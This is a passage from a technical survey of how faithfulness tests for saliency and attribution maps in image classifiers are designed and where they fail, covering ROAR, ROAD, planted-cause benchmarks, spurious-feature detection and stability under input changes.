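Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures therefore remained, but the original network couldn't use it.

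Their solution was to retrain every time, a procedure they called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

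Because the new networks were trained on images with holes, a quick fall in accuracy suggests that the map identified informative pixels. A small experiment with artificial data supports this reasoning. Each example had 16 features, only four of them informative, and the researchers deliberately removed the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made this useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until the informative features began to be removed.

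Several popular methods did badly on real images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after the top 90% of pixels are removed, so lower is better.

| Ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random.

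The first three methods may still have some value. They did badly partly because pixels were ranked from most positive to most negative, which left strong negative evidence until last. Squaring the scores, without any averaging, made these methods slightly better than random. People also look mostly at the brightest part of a map, and the differences there were small. With 10% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 72.7% for the random ranking, 73.2% for Integrated Gradients and 69.2% for VarGrad.

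The shape of the highlighted area probably mattered too. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation didn't reduce accuracy, whereas Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues hadn't tested, was among the best methods. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but about as well once the researchers smoothed its maps. A map's ROAR score therefore seems to improve with smoothness as well as faithfulness.

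### A retrained network is a different network

The more basic objection to ROAR is that it never tests the network that the map explains. In Zech and colleagues' hospital detector, dozens of regions were each enough to identify the hospital. If a network used only the metal token and a map correctly highlighted it, a network retrained without it could learn to use another region and stay accurate, so ROAR would give the correct map a bad score.

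ROAR can also give a high score to a map that does not reflect the classifier. A program that outlined tumours without using the classifier would probably score very well, because removing the tumours takes away evidence that any new network would need. *GANMEX* (2020) points out more generally that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, rather than those of a particular model.

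Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate isn't the original one. But they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network, and that removing pixels in several stages should reveal redundancy. The second argument works only if the map ranks all the redundant features highly. If the original network used only one of them, a faithful map wouldn't rank the others highly.

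### Filling the holes less conspicuously

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the holes can also distort the retraining test by revealing the correct answer. Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the test removes it and leaves a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network can learn to use the hole's position to predict the answer, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

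They express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the image after filling:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask is obvious from the filled image, such as when every hole has the same colour.

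The masks leaked a lot of information about the image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks without the pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. A network trained on the full images reached 85%.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours are 60, 60, 60 and 90 and the diagonal ones are 60, 60, 90 and 90, the missing pixel gets 270/6 + 300/12 = 70. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't easily detect the averaging.

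With this filling, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave much more similar rankings of eight methods:

| Rank correlation between | Constant colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retraining and not retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
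| Retraining and not retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is unnecessary. Skipping it also avoids the objection about testing a different network, and it reduced the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

This is an improvement, but two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong. Inconspicuous filling also tends to leave the evidence in place. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so if a map highlights scattered pixels, ROAD puts back something close to what it removed. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion because they found that a good classifier could recover what small blurred patches hid. A tester has to accept either some leftover evidence or some artificial evidence, and the best compromise probably depends on the network and the size of the removed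 regions.

### Do the tests agree with one another?

Tests that all measure faithfulness should rank methods in roughly the same order. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues checked this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using a CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), and an edge detector that ignores the network.

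The ranking of methods reversed when the team removed pixels in the opposite order. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the team removed the most important pixels first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the team removed the least important first, which should keep the score high for as long as possible. Edge detectors assign low values to flat areas such as sky, and painting over part of the sky changes little. A map can therefore do well on this test without containing any information about the network.

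The team also used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether the methods ranked in the same order on different images. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. So the method with the best average score may not be the best one for a particular image.

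Different scores for the same maps didn't agree well either. Deletion and a test that removes one pixel at a time had correlations between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the method. Even two versions of deletion that differed only in the replacement colour had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network, so they present these results as an illustration of what can go wrong. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) adopted two of these reliability checks for their own scores in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, and found little other research evaluating such scores.

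Some of the disagreements can be explained. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion, where they restore useful secondary evidence. It favors deletion because that test starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from something the network has never seen. The size of the removed regions may also matter. Guided backpropagation beat the gradient when Binder and colleagues blurred whole patches, but did worse when Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the individual pixels and retrained the network.

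Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from experiments that existing evaluations don't compare maps fairly or meaningfully, partly because each evaluation makes implicit assumptions. This is a reasonable warning against ranking maps whose scores are close, but it is too pessimistic about cases where a map scores much better than a random ranking of pixels. Such a large difference is hard to explain unless the map highlights something the network uses.

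### A test on breast MRI scans

A September 2026 study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much what replaces the removed pixels can matter for a modern medical network. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each of one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. A Vision Transformer processed each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combined the slices into one prediction.

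The study tested seven methods: last-layer attention, attention rollout, gradient-weighted rollout, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, and two other combinations of attention and gradients called Grad-SAM and GMAR. It removed patches in steps of 5%, using four removal methods. Three of these replaced the patches with a fixed value, which was either "black" or "white", both outside the range of the test images, or the darkest value in each image. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patches from the transformer's attention calculation, so the network ran only on the remaining patches. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for the class-specific maps, where lower is better.

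| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely distinguishable from a random ranking, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, both were clearly better than random. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed, from 0.347 to 0.336, while the random ranking's rose from 0.355 to 0.512. Black patches probably disrupted the prediction wherever they were, so even a random ranking made the confidence fall quickly. Someone who tested only with black patches could have concluded that none of the maps worked.

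Attention masking seems the best of the four options, and Poolpol and colleagues used it for the rest of their tests. But it works only for transformers, and a network trained on complete scans may still behave unusually when most of a scan is missing.

HiResCAM's poor result doesn't contradict Draelos and Carin's proof, which requires a single fully connected layer after the feature maps. Here, the patch vectors still had to pass through the second transformer, whose attention and normalisation make the score a nonlinear function of them. Grad-CAM has no guarantee in this network either, so its better result is an empirical finding about this model. Averaging the gradients may have removed some noise.

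The deletion test favours class-specific maps such as Grad-CAM's over attention maps, because it tracks the confidence in one class. An attention map may also highlight evidence for "benign" when the test is measuring "malignant", and removing that evidence could raise the score. When the team averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention. HiResCAM's score rose only from 0.417 to 0.421, so it then scored better than Grad-CAM. The averaged maps also used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative ones, so class information may not explain the whole change.

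The classifier was right on only 57% of the test samples and found 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that a method should be faithful to a weak model too, but the ranking of methods could be different for a stronger model, which may be more confident and use different features. Because the study used one model and 116 test samples, it is better evidence that how removed pixels are filled matters than that Grad-CAM is best for breast MRI.

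Other researchers still paint over patches. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) used the median colour of the training images to reduce artefacts. They compared two Vision Transformers that classified birds, one of which they had first trained to write captions. The caption-trained network's confidence fell faster as they covered the highlighted patches. They interpret this as a difference in what the networks learned, but one network could also be more sensitive to plain patches. Covering patches in random order for each network would help to separate the two explanations.

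### Scoring a map against the question

Even a perfect way of removing pixels would not settle which output to measure. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test should match the user's question. It classifies questions by whether they are about one class ("Why husky?") or a contrast ("Why husky and not Shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a specific class or a broader group ("Why dog?").

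One score can't cover all of these questions. Suppose the fur in a photograph adds 3 to the logits of both "husky" and "Shih-tzu", while the ears add 1 to "husky" and subtract 1 from "Shih-tzu". Removing the fur lowers the husky logit by 3 but leaves its lead over "Shih-tzu" unchanged. Removing the ears lowers the husky logit by only 1 but reduces the lead by 2. A map that ranks the fur first is therefore right for "Why husky?" but wrong for "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". An ordinary deletion test on the husky logit would give this map a good score in both cases.

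Elisha and colleagues find that existing tests focus mostly on the first kind of question. They propose four new scores to cover the others, and use their framework to evaluate ten methods on four architectures and three datasets. This is a sensible response to much of the disagreement between tests, some of which may arise because the tests measure different things. It doesn't settle what should replace the removed pixels, or whether a high score makes a map useful to people.

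### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer in sentences, so they have no single class probability to track. Gong and colleagues measured how likely one such model was to produce its original answer after they altered the image. They rescaled this likelihood so that the blank image scored 0 and the original image 100.

The insertion results show that unfamiliar pictures are still a problem. On one dataset, restoring the top 5% of pixels to a blank canvas gave negative scores for all seven methods, from −2.7 to −11.8, meaning that the original answer became less likely than with the blank canvas alone. AttnLRP had the worst score at 5% (−11.8) and the best at 30% (39.7), so reporting only one of these percentages would give a misleading impression of the method.

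Gong and colleagues also used their maps to train the model. People had drawn boxes around the part of each picture needed to answer a question, and training rewarded the model for the share of the map's total strength that fell inside the box. In a larger version of the model, this share rose from 19.3% before training to 30.1% afterwards. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher than with similar training without this reward.

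They treat a larger share inside the box as a sign of more faithful reasoning, but it measures plausibility. The higher accuracy suggests that the model learned to use the pictures better. However, their maps leave out indirect effects, so the model could also earn the reward by using the background indirectly. A deletion test on the trained model would check for this better than the overlap with the boxes does.

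## Does the map find a cause that was planted in advance?

Most tests that compare a map with a human-drawn box or outline measure plausibility. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses three common scores of this kind. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's outline. Top-K intersection measures how much the K highest-scoring pixels overlap the outline. Relevance rank accuracy selects as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the outline contains and measures the fraction that fall inside it.

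Suppose a husky fills 20 of a picture's 100 patches, and a classifier identifies it using only 20 patches of snow. A faithful map would highlight the snow and score zero on all three measures, because the snow lies outside the husky. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that their own tumour and object scores have this problem.

One remedy is to build the data or the model so that the tester knows the true cause. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with a formula that outputs the fraction of the object's pixels left visible:

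v(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|

S is the set of visible pixels and G is the set of pixels in the object. If the object has 200 pixels and a mask leaves 50 visible, the output is 0.25. Every object pixel matters equally and no other pixel matters, so the object's outline is the correct map. But a formula has no feature maps, so it can't be used to test class activation maps, and a method that explains the formula well may still fail on a trained network. Other benchmarks therefore use real networks and control what the networks can learn from.

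### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from ten classes onto scenes from ten classes, in every combination, to make 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. They then removed either the object or the scene to check what each network needed.

| Accuracy on | Object and scene | Object on grey | Scene alone |
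|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene classifier | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the object classifier had to use only the object, and the scene classifier only the scene. A good map should therefore give the object much more importance for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the attribution maps, slightly less than the concept method TCAV. Guided backpropagation tended to give similar maps for both classifiers, even though the object mattered to only one of them.

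In a finer-grained version of this test, Yang and Kim pasted dogs into every picture of some scene classes and trained scene classifiers on them. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dogs lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When every class had them, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The dog thus mattered less to the classifier when more classes contained it. Grad-CAM's highlight on the dog closely tracked this decline, while most other maps changed much less.

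Yang and Kim tested for false positives by adding a dog-like patch to each picture and adjusting its pixels until the network's logits were almost the same as without it. In over 80% of pictures, most methods still gave that region much more importance than they had without the patch. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did better. However, the network may still have used the patch, because parts of the dog could raise the score while others lower it by the same amount. Since Yang and Kim displayed only positive attributions, a faithful map could then highlight the dog and fail the test.

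### Forcing a network to use an artefact

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that planting a feature doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. If a watermark and a tumour both predict the label, the network can rely on either. They therefore made the original evidence useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species.
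2. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the bird says nothing about the new label.
3. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image with the positive label.
4. Train a network and keep it only if its test accuracy is above 95%.

Without the artefact, the expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of r and 1 − r, which is 50% here. A network with 95% accuracy must therefore be using the artefact. The test measures what share of the map's total strength, ignoring signs, falls in the area where the artefact can appear:

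share = Σ |sᵢ| over that area / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

The area includes every place where the watermark could have been, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative class.

Zhou and colleagues expected a share close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the areas covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The maps often found a watermark more easily than its absence. SHAP also did better with more visible watermarks, although people most need help with artefacts they can't easily see.

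The 100% target is too strict, though. Suppose the watermark adds 10 to the score when present and subtracts 10 when absent, and eight other patches each add or subtract 1. The other patches total at most 8, so they can never change the prediction, and accuracy is perfect. A correct map of contributions would still put only 10/18, or 56%, of its strength on the watermark. High accuracy shows that the watermark determines the decision, but the other patches can still affect the score. So SHAP's 69% may be less of a failure than it looks, although this doesn't explain why the results varied so much between artefacts.

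Before using an attribution method on a real model, developers should train a similar model that has to rely on a known feature and check that the method highlights that feature.

### The block with no information

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) stacked two blocks in each image. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained the same square pattern in every image. The digit was at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

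The gradient maps highlighted both the block with the digit and the block without it. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image and retrained the networks, the maps highlighted only the digit. They call the first result feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

A two-input model shows how leakage can arise. In each example, one of the inputs a and b is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other is 0. The model f = a + b classifies every example correctly, but its gradient is always (1, 1), so the map marks the empty position as strongly as the one with the evidence. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer, where the gradient can be equally large at every position that sometimes holds evidence and zero at positions that never do.

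The gradient is correct here, because evidence in the empty position would change the score. Users misread it only if they assume that a position the score is sensitive to must have contributed to the score.

Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also leaked attribution onto the uninformative block. The result for occlusion is surprising, because covering that block shouldn't have changed the score. Either the block affected the score without changing the predicted class, or the covering square created a new shape that the network reacted to. In the first case, the planted answer would again be correct for the decision but not for the score.

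Leakage disappeared in networks with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes chosen to fool it. Shah and colleagues found a similar difference on ordinary photographs. They retrained networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, the pixels with the smallest gradients worked better when they kept fewer than about 40% of the pixels, but for adversarially trained networks, those with the largest gradients worked better. Like ROAR, this experiment has the weakness of testing new networks, but it suggests that the reliability of a gradient map depends partly on how the network was trained.

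### Birds with removable parts

The benchmarks above mostly test whether a map finds the right region. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) also tested whether maps rank several causes correctly. It used rendered images of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can draw the same bird without its beak, which avoids the grey holes that complicate deletion tests. Half of the training images had parts removed at random, so the incomplete birds used in the tests resembled images the network was trained on.

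They removed each part in turn, recorded how much the logit changed, and compared these changes with the importance the map gave each part. The table shows the average rank correlation.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

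RISE's 0.58 was the highest among the 24 combinations of method and network. The maps were better at separating parts that mattered from parts that didn't. When the team kept only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important, the predicted class stayed the same in 86–94% of images, depending on the network. A user can probably trust such a map to show that the beak and tail mattered, but not which of them mattered more.

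Part of the low correlation may come from the reference. Like occlusion, the test misses parts that can substitute for each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. This could explain why every method did badly on ResNet-50, if the network relied on several interchangeable parts.

The prototype network that Rudin recommended had a correlation of −0.52, although Hesse and colleagues caution against comparing different types of explanation directly. About 26% of the patches the network presented as evidence didn't touch any part of the bird that the team could remove.

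### Do easy targets flatter the maps?

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) plants a cause by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Networks classify the shapes with about 99% accuracy, and the background doesn't predict the class, so the paper treats the whole shape as the correct map. This is reasonable for judging highlights on the background, but a network might recognise a triangle from one corner, in which case a map that left the other two corners blank would be right.

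*Feature salience* (2026) warns more generally that maps may highlight whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative. For example, artificial lesions inserted into medical images may be so conspicuous that they inflate a method's score. The paper recommends planting features that blend into their surroundings. Yang and Kim's finding supports this concern, since most methods highlighted the conspicuous dog-like patch even though it had almost no net effect.

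Success on a planted cause is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a real scan. Failure is more informative because, as Yang and Kim argue, a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

### Spurious features that someone suspects

Many people use attribution maps to look for spurious features, and planted features can test this use directly. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tried several kinds of fault, including one where every bird was placed in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy.

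Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. On the similarity measure SSIM, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best on the ROAR test, scored below 0.08. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on a second comparison, which was lenient because it weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background. They concluded that the methods could reveal the spurious background.

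Zhou and colleagues dispute the reference because a network they trained on the same data could also classify the animals without the backgrounds. Some of the importance that the maps assigned to the animal could therefore have been correct.

The maps did not reveal wrong labels. The team flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared maps of the same image from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with its wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This is unsurprising because a network can use the same pixels to call an animal a dog or a bird. A wrong label, unlike a spurious background, has no location in the image for a heat map to show.

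### Spurious features that nobody suspects

The researchers in the background experiment knew what they had planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed more than 85% of the predictions to "pre-puberty". For normal networks, adding the tag changed fewer than 10%.

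They compared the maps using SSIM. The ideal map marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present, network uses it: similarity to the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag present, network ignores it: similarity to the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

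The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it (first row), but they seem to highlight it nearly as much when the network ignores it (second row). In a similar experiment with dog breeds, the gradient map matched the ideal map better when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it used it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore not evidence that the network relies on the tag, though it is a reason to test whether it does.

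The third row represents a user who looks only at X-rays without the tag. Guided backpropagation gives similar maps for both networks, so nothing looks wrong. The other methods' maps differ more, but the study didn't report how much the maps of two normal networks differ. A user couldn't infer a missing tag from the difference anyway.

A user who knows about the tag can choose images that contain it, request the map for the class it predicts, and recognise a highlight there as a problem. Without that knowledge, the user might see a highlight on a wrist bone and think of a medical reason for it. The methods performed poorly on a blurred background even when the researchers knew about it, probably because blur changes the texture of a large area instead of adding an object that a map could highlight.

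Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a spurious feature, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such features. People who saw only the predictions gave a median of 4. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV results, which name the concept.

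Maps work best when the user already suspects a particular feature, but that user can test the suspicion directly, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Maps are least reliable for finding features that nobody suspects, which is where they would be most useful. They do sometimes find such features, though. For example, clustering many maps revealed the blue padding around aeroplanes.

### Information that people can't see

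In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the measures used in the 2022 study. On a toy task with simple shapes, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, which itself scored 1.000. The problem may be smaller on the X-rays, since Adebayo and colleagues found that two larger random images had an SSIM close to zero.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a second classifier. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted artefact and 100 that didn't, then used maps from 70 of each to train the second classifier to tell the two groups apart. On maps from the remaining networks, its accuracy was 80% when the artefact was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier was often right even when the artefact was missing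 from the image, with 84–90% accuracy for images of the class that the artefact predicted.

Heat maps therefore contain more information about spurious features than people notice. But the second classifier learned from networks with the same artefact, so somebody had to know about the artefact to train it. The result doesn't show that anyone can extract this information for a feature they have never thought of.

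### Chest X-rays

Nobody knows the true cause of a prediction on an ordinary chest X-ray, so researchers usually test whether the map highlights the diseased area. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods on three types of network. They measured how well the maps matched radiologists' outlines of disease, and how well other radiologists matched the same outlines. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small and irregularly shaped abnormalities, and Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

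If a hospital wants to use the maps to show doctors where the disease is, overlap with a radiologist's outline is the right measure, and by that measure the maps weren't good enough.

The results provide much less evidence about faithfulness. A map that misses a small nodule gets a low overlap score whether the network used something else, the method misrepresented the network, or the nodule was smaller than one cell of the last layer's grid.

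A good match between map and lesion is more informative if the method depends on the network's weights and the lesions appear in varied places, because the map would then be unlikely to keep highlighting lesions that the network ignored. The link with confidence also suggests that the network uses the lesions, since a network that has found the lesion should usually be more certain. But even with a good match, the network may also have used a hospital tag.

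## Does the map survive changes that should not matter?

Unlike randomization tests, stability tests change something that shouldn't matter to the prediction and check whether the map stays the same. If the map changes, the attribution method may be unreliable. But the network may also have reached its answer differently, in which case a faithful map should change too. A stability test is therefore most convincing when it can show that the network still reaches its answer in the same way.

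### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a change that leaves the network's calculation intact. They added the same vector m to every input and replaced the bias b of each first-layer neuron with b − w·m. The neuron's weighted sum is then the same as before:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

If we add a constant to every input and adjust the first layer's bias to cancel it, every later activation stays the same, so the network still reaches its output in the same way. For example, if we add 3 to every input of the network f(x) = 2x + 1, the corrected network is 2x − 5.

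| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 for both | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moved from 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 |

Kindermans and colleagues took a network that classified MNIST digits and shifted the input pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps before and after the shift, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changed.

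These failures come from using zero as the baseline. Zero means black in the original range and white in the shifted one, so the methods compared the digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was black in both versions, because the baseline then shifted by the same amount as the digit.

The problem returned when Kindermans and colleagues added a picture to every image. When they added a checkerboard, it appeared in the Integrated Gradients map even with a black baseline. When they then added a faint drawing of a cat, designed for one digit, several methods highlighted a cat as the explanation for that digit. Integrated Gradients would have given the original map if the baseline had contained the same cat, because the difference between image and baseline would not have changed.

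The test therefore mainly shows that users of Integrated Gradients must choose the baseline carefully. Many image pipelines subtract an average colour before passing the image to the network, so a baseline of zero may mean grey when the user thinks it means black. Gradient times input and basic LRP have a baseline of zero built in, so their maps depend on this preprocessing even if the user is unaware of it.

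### Changing the image too little to see

Yeh and colleagues measure stability by max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the map φ that any change to the image of size r or less can cause:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Software usually estimates the most a map can change under small changes to the image by sampling nearby images, so it can miss the worst case. A lower score is better, but a map that is the same for every image gets a perfect score of zero. *COSE* (2023) therefore also checks that maps change when the model's output changes, and reports that the two goals often conflict.

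A network that outputs the larger of two pixels, f = b + ReLU(a − b), can have an unstable map even when its output is stable. The gradient is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01). The output is 1.01 at both points, but all the importance moves from one pixel to the other. For perturbations of size up to r = 0.02, the max-sensitivity of the gradient at (1.01, 1) is about 1.41, although the output can't change by more than 0.02. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also switches, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). SHAP is stable here and gives each pixel about half the score at both points.

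*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that small changes to an image can substantially alter a real network's attribution map without changing its prediction. The researchers altered 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly, changing each pixel by at most 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. After random changes of this size, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average, although the overall shape of the maps changed little. Deliberately chosen changes had a much larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlight moved to a cloud above the truck, while the network still predicted "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was harder to manipulate than the plain gradient or DeepLIFT, but it could still be manipulated.

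In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images so that their maps matched a chosen target. An altered photograph of a dog produced a map that looked like the map of a cat, and another picture's map spelled out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. This worked for all six methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. In tests on 100 images per method, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001.

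### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the instability of gradient maps by the curvature of the network's function. All the images with a given score form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it greatly changes the gradient's direction but leaves the score the same. In the two-pixel example, this surface has a right-angled corner where a = b. In deep ReLU networks, the surface consists of many flat pieces joined at corners.

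The remedy is to round off the corners. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

A large β makes it almost identical to ReLU, and a small β makes it smoother. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

change in the gradient's direction ≤ |λ| × d ≤ β × C × d

where d is the distance travelled along the surface, λ is the strongest curvature nearby and C depends on the weights. They therefore keep the original network for predictions but compute the map on a copy with softplus and a β of about 1. In the two-pixel example, the gradient then changes only from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025).

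Smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and attacks designed for the smoothed maps were less successful. SmoothGrad worked about as well but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. For a network with a single neuron, the two methods are equivalent if SmoothGrad's noise follows a particular distribution.

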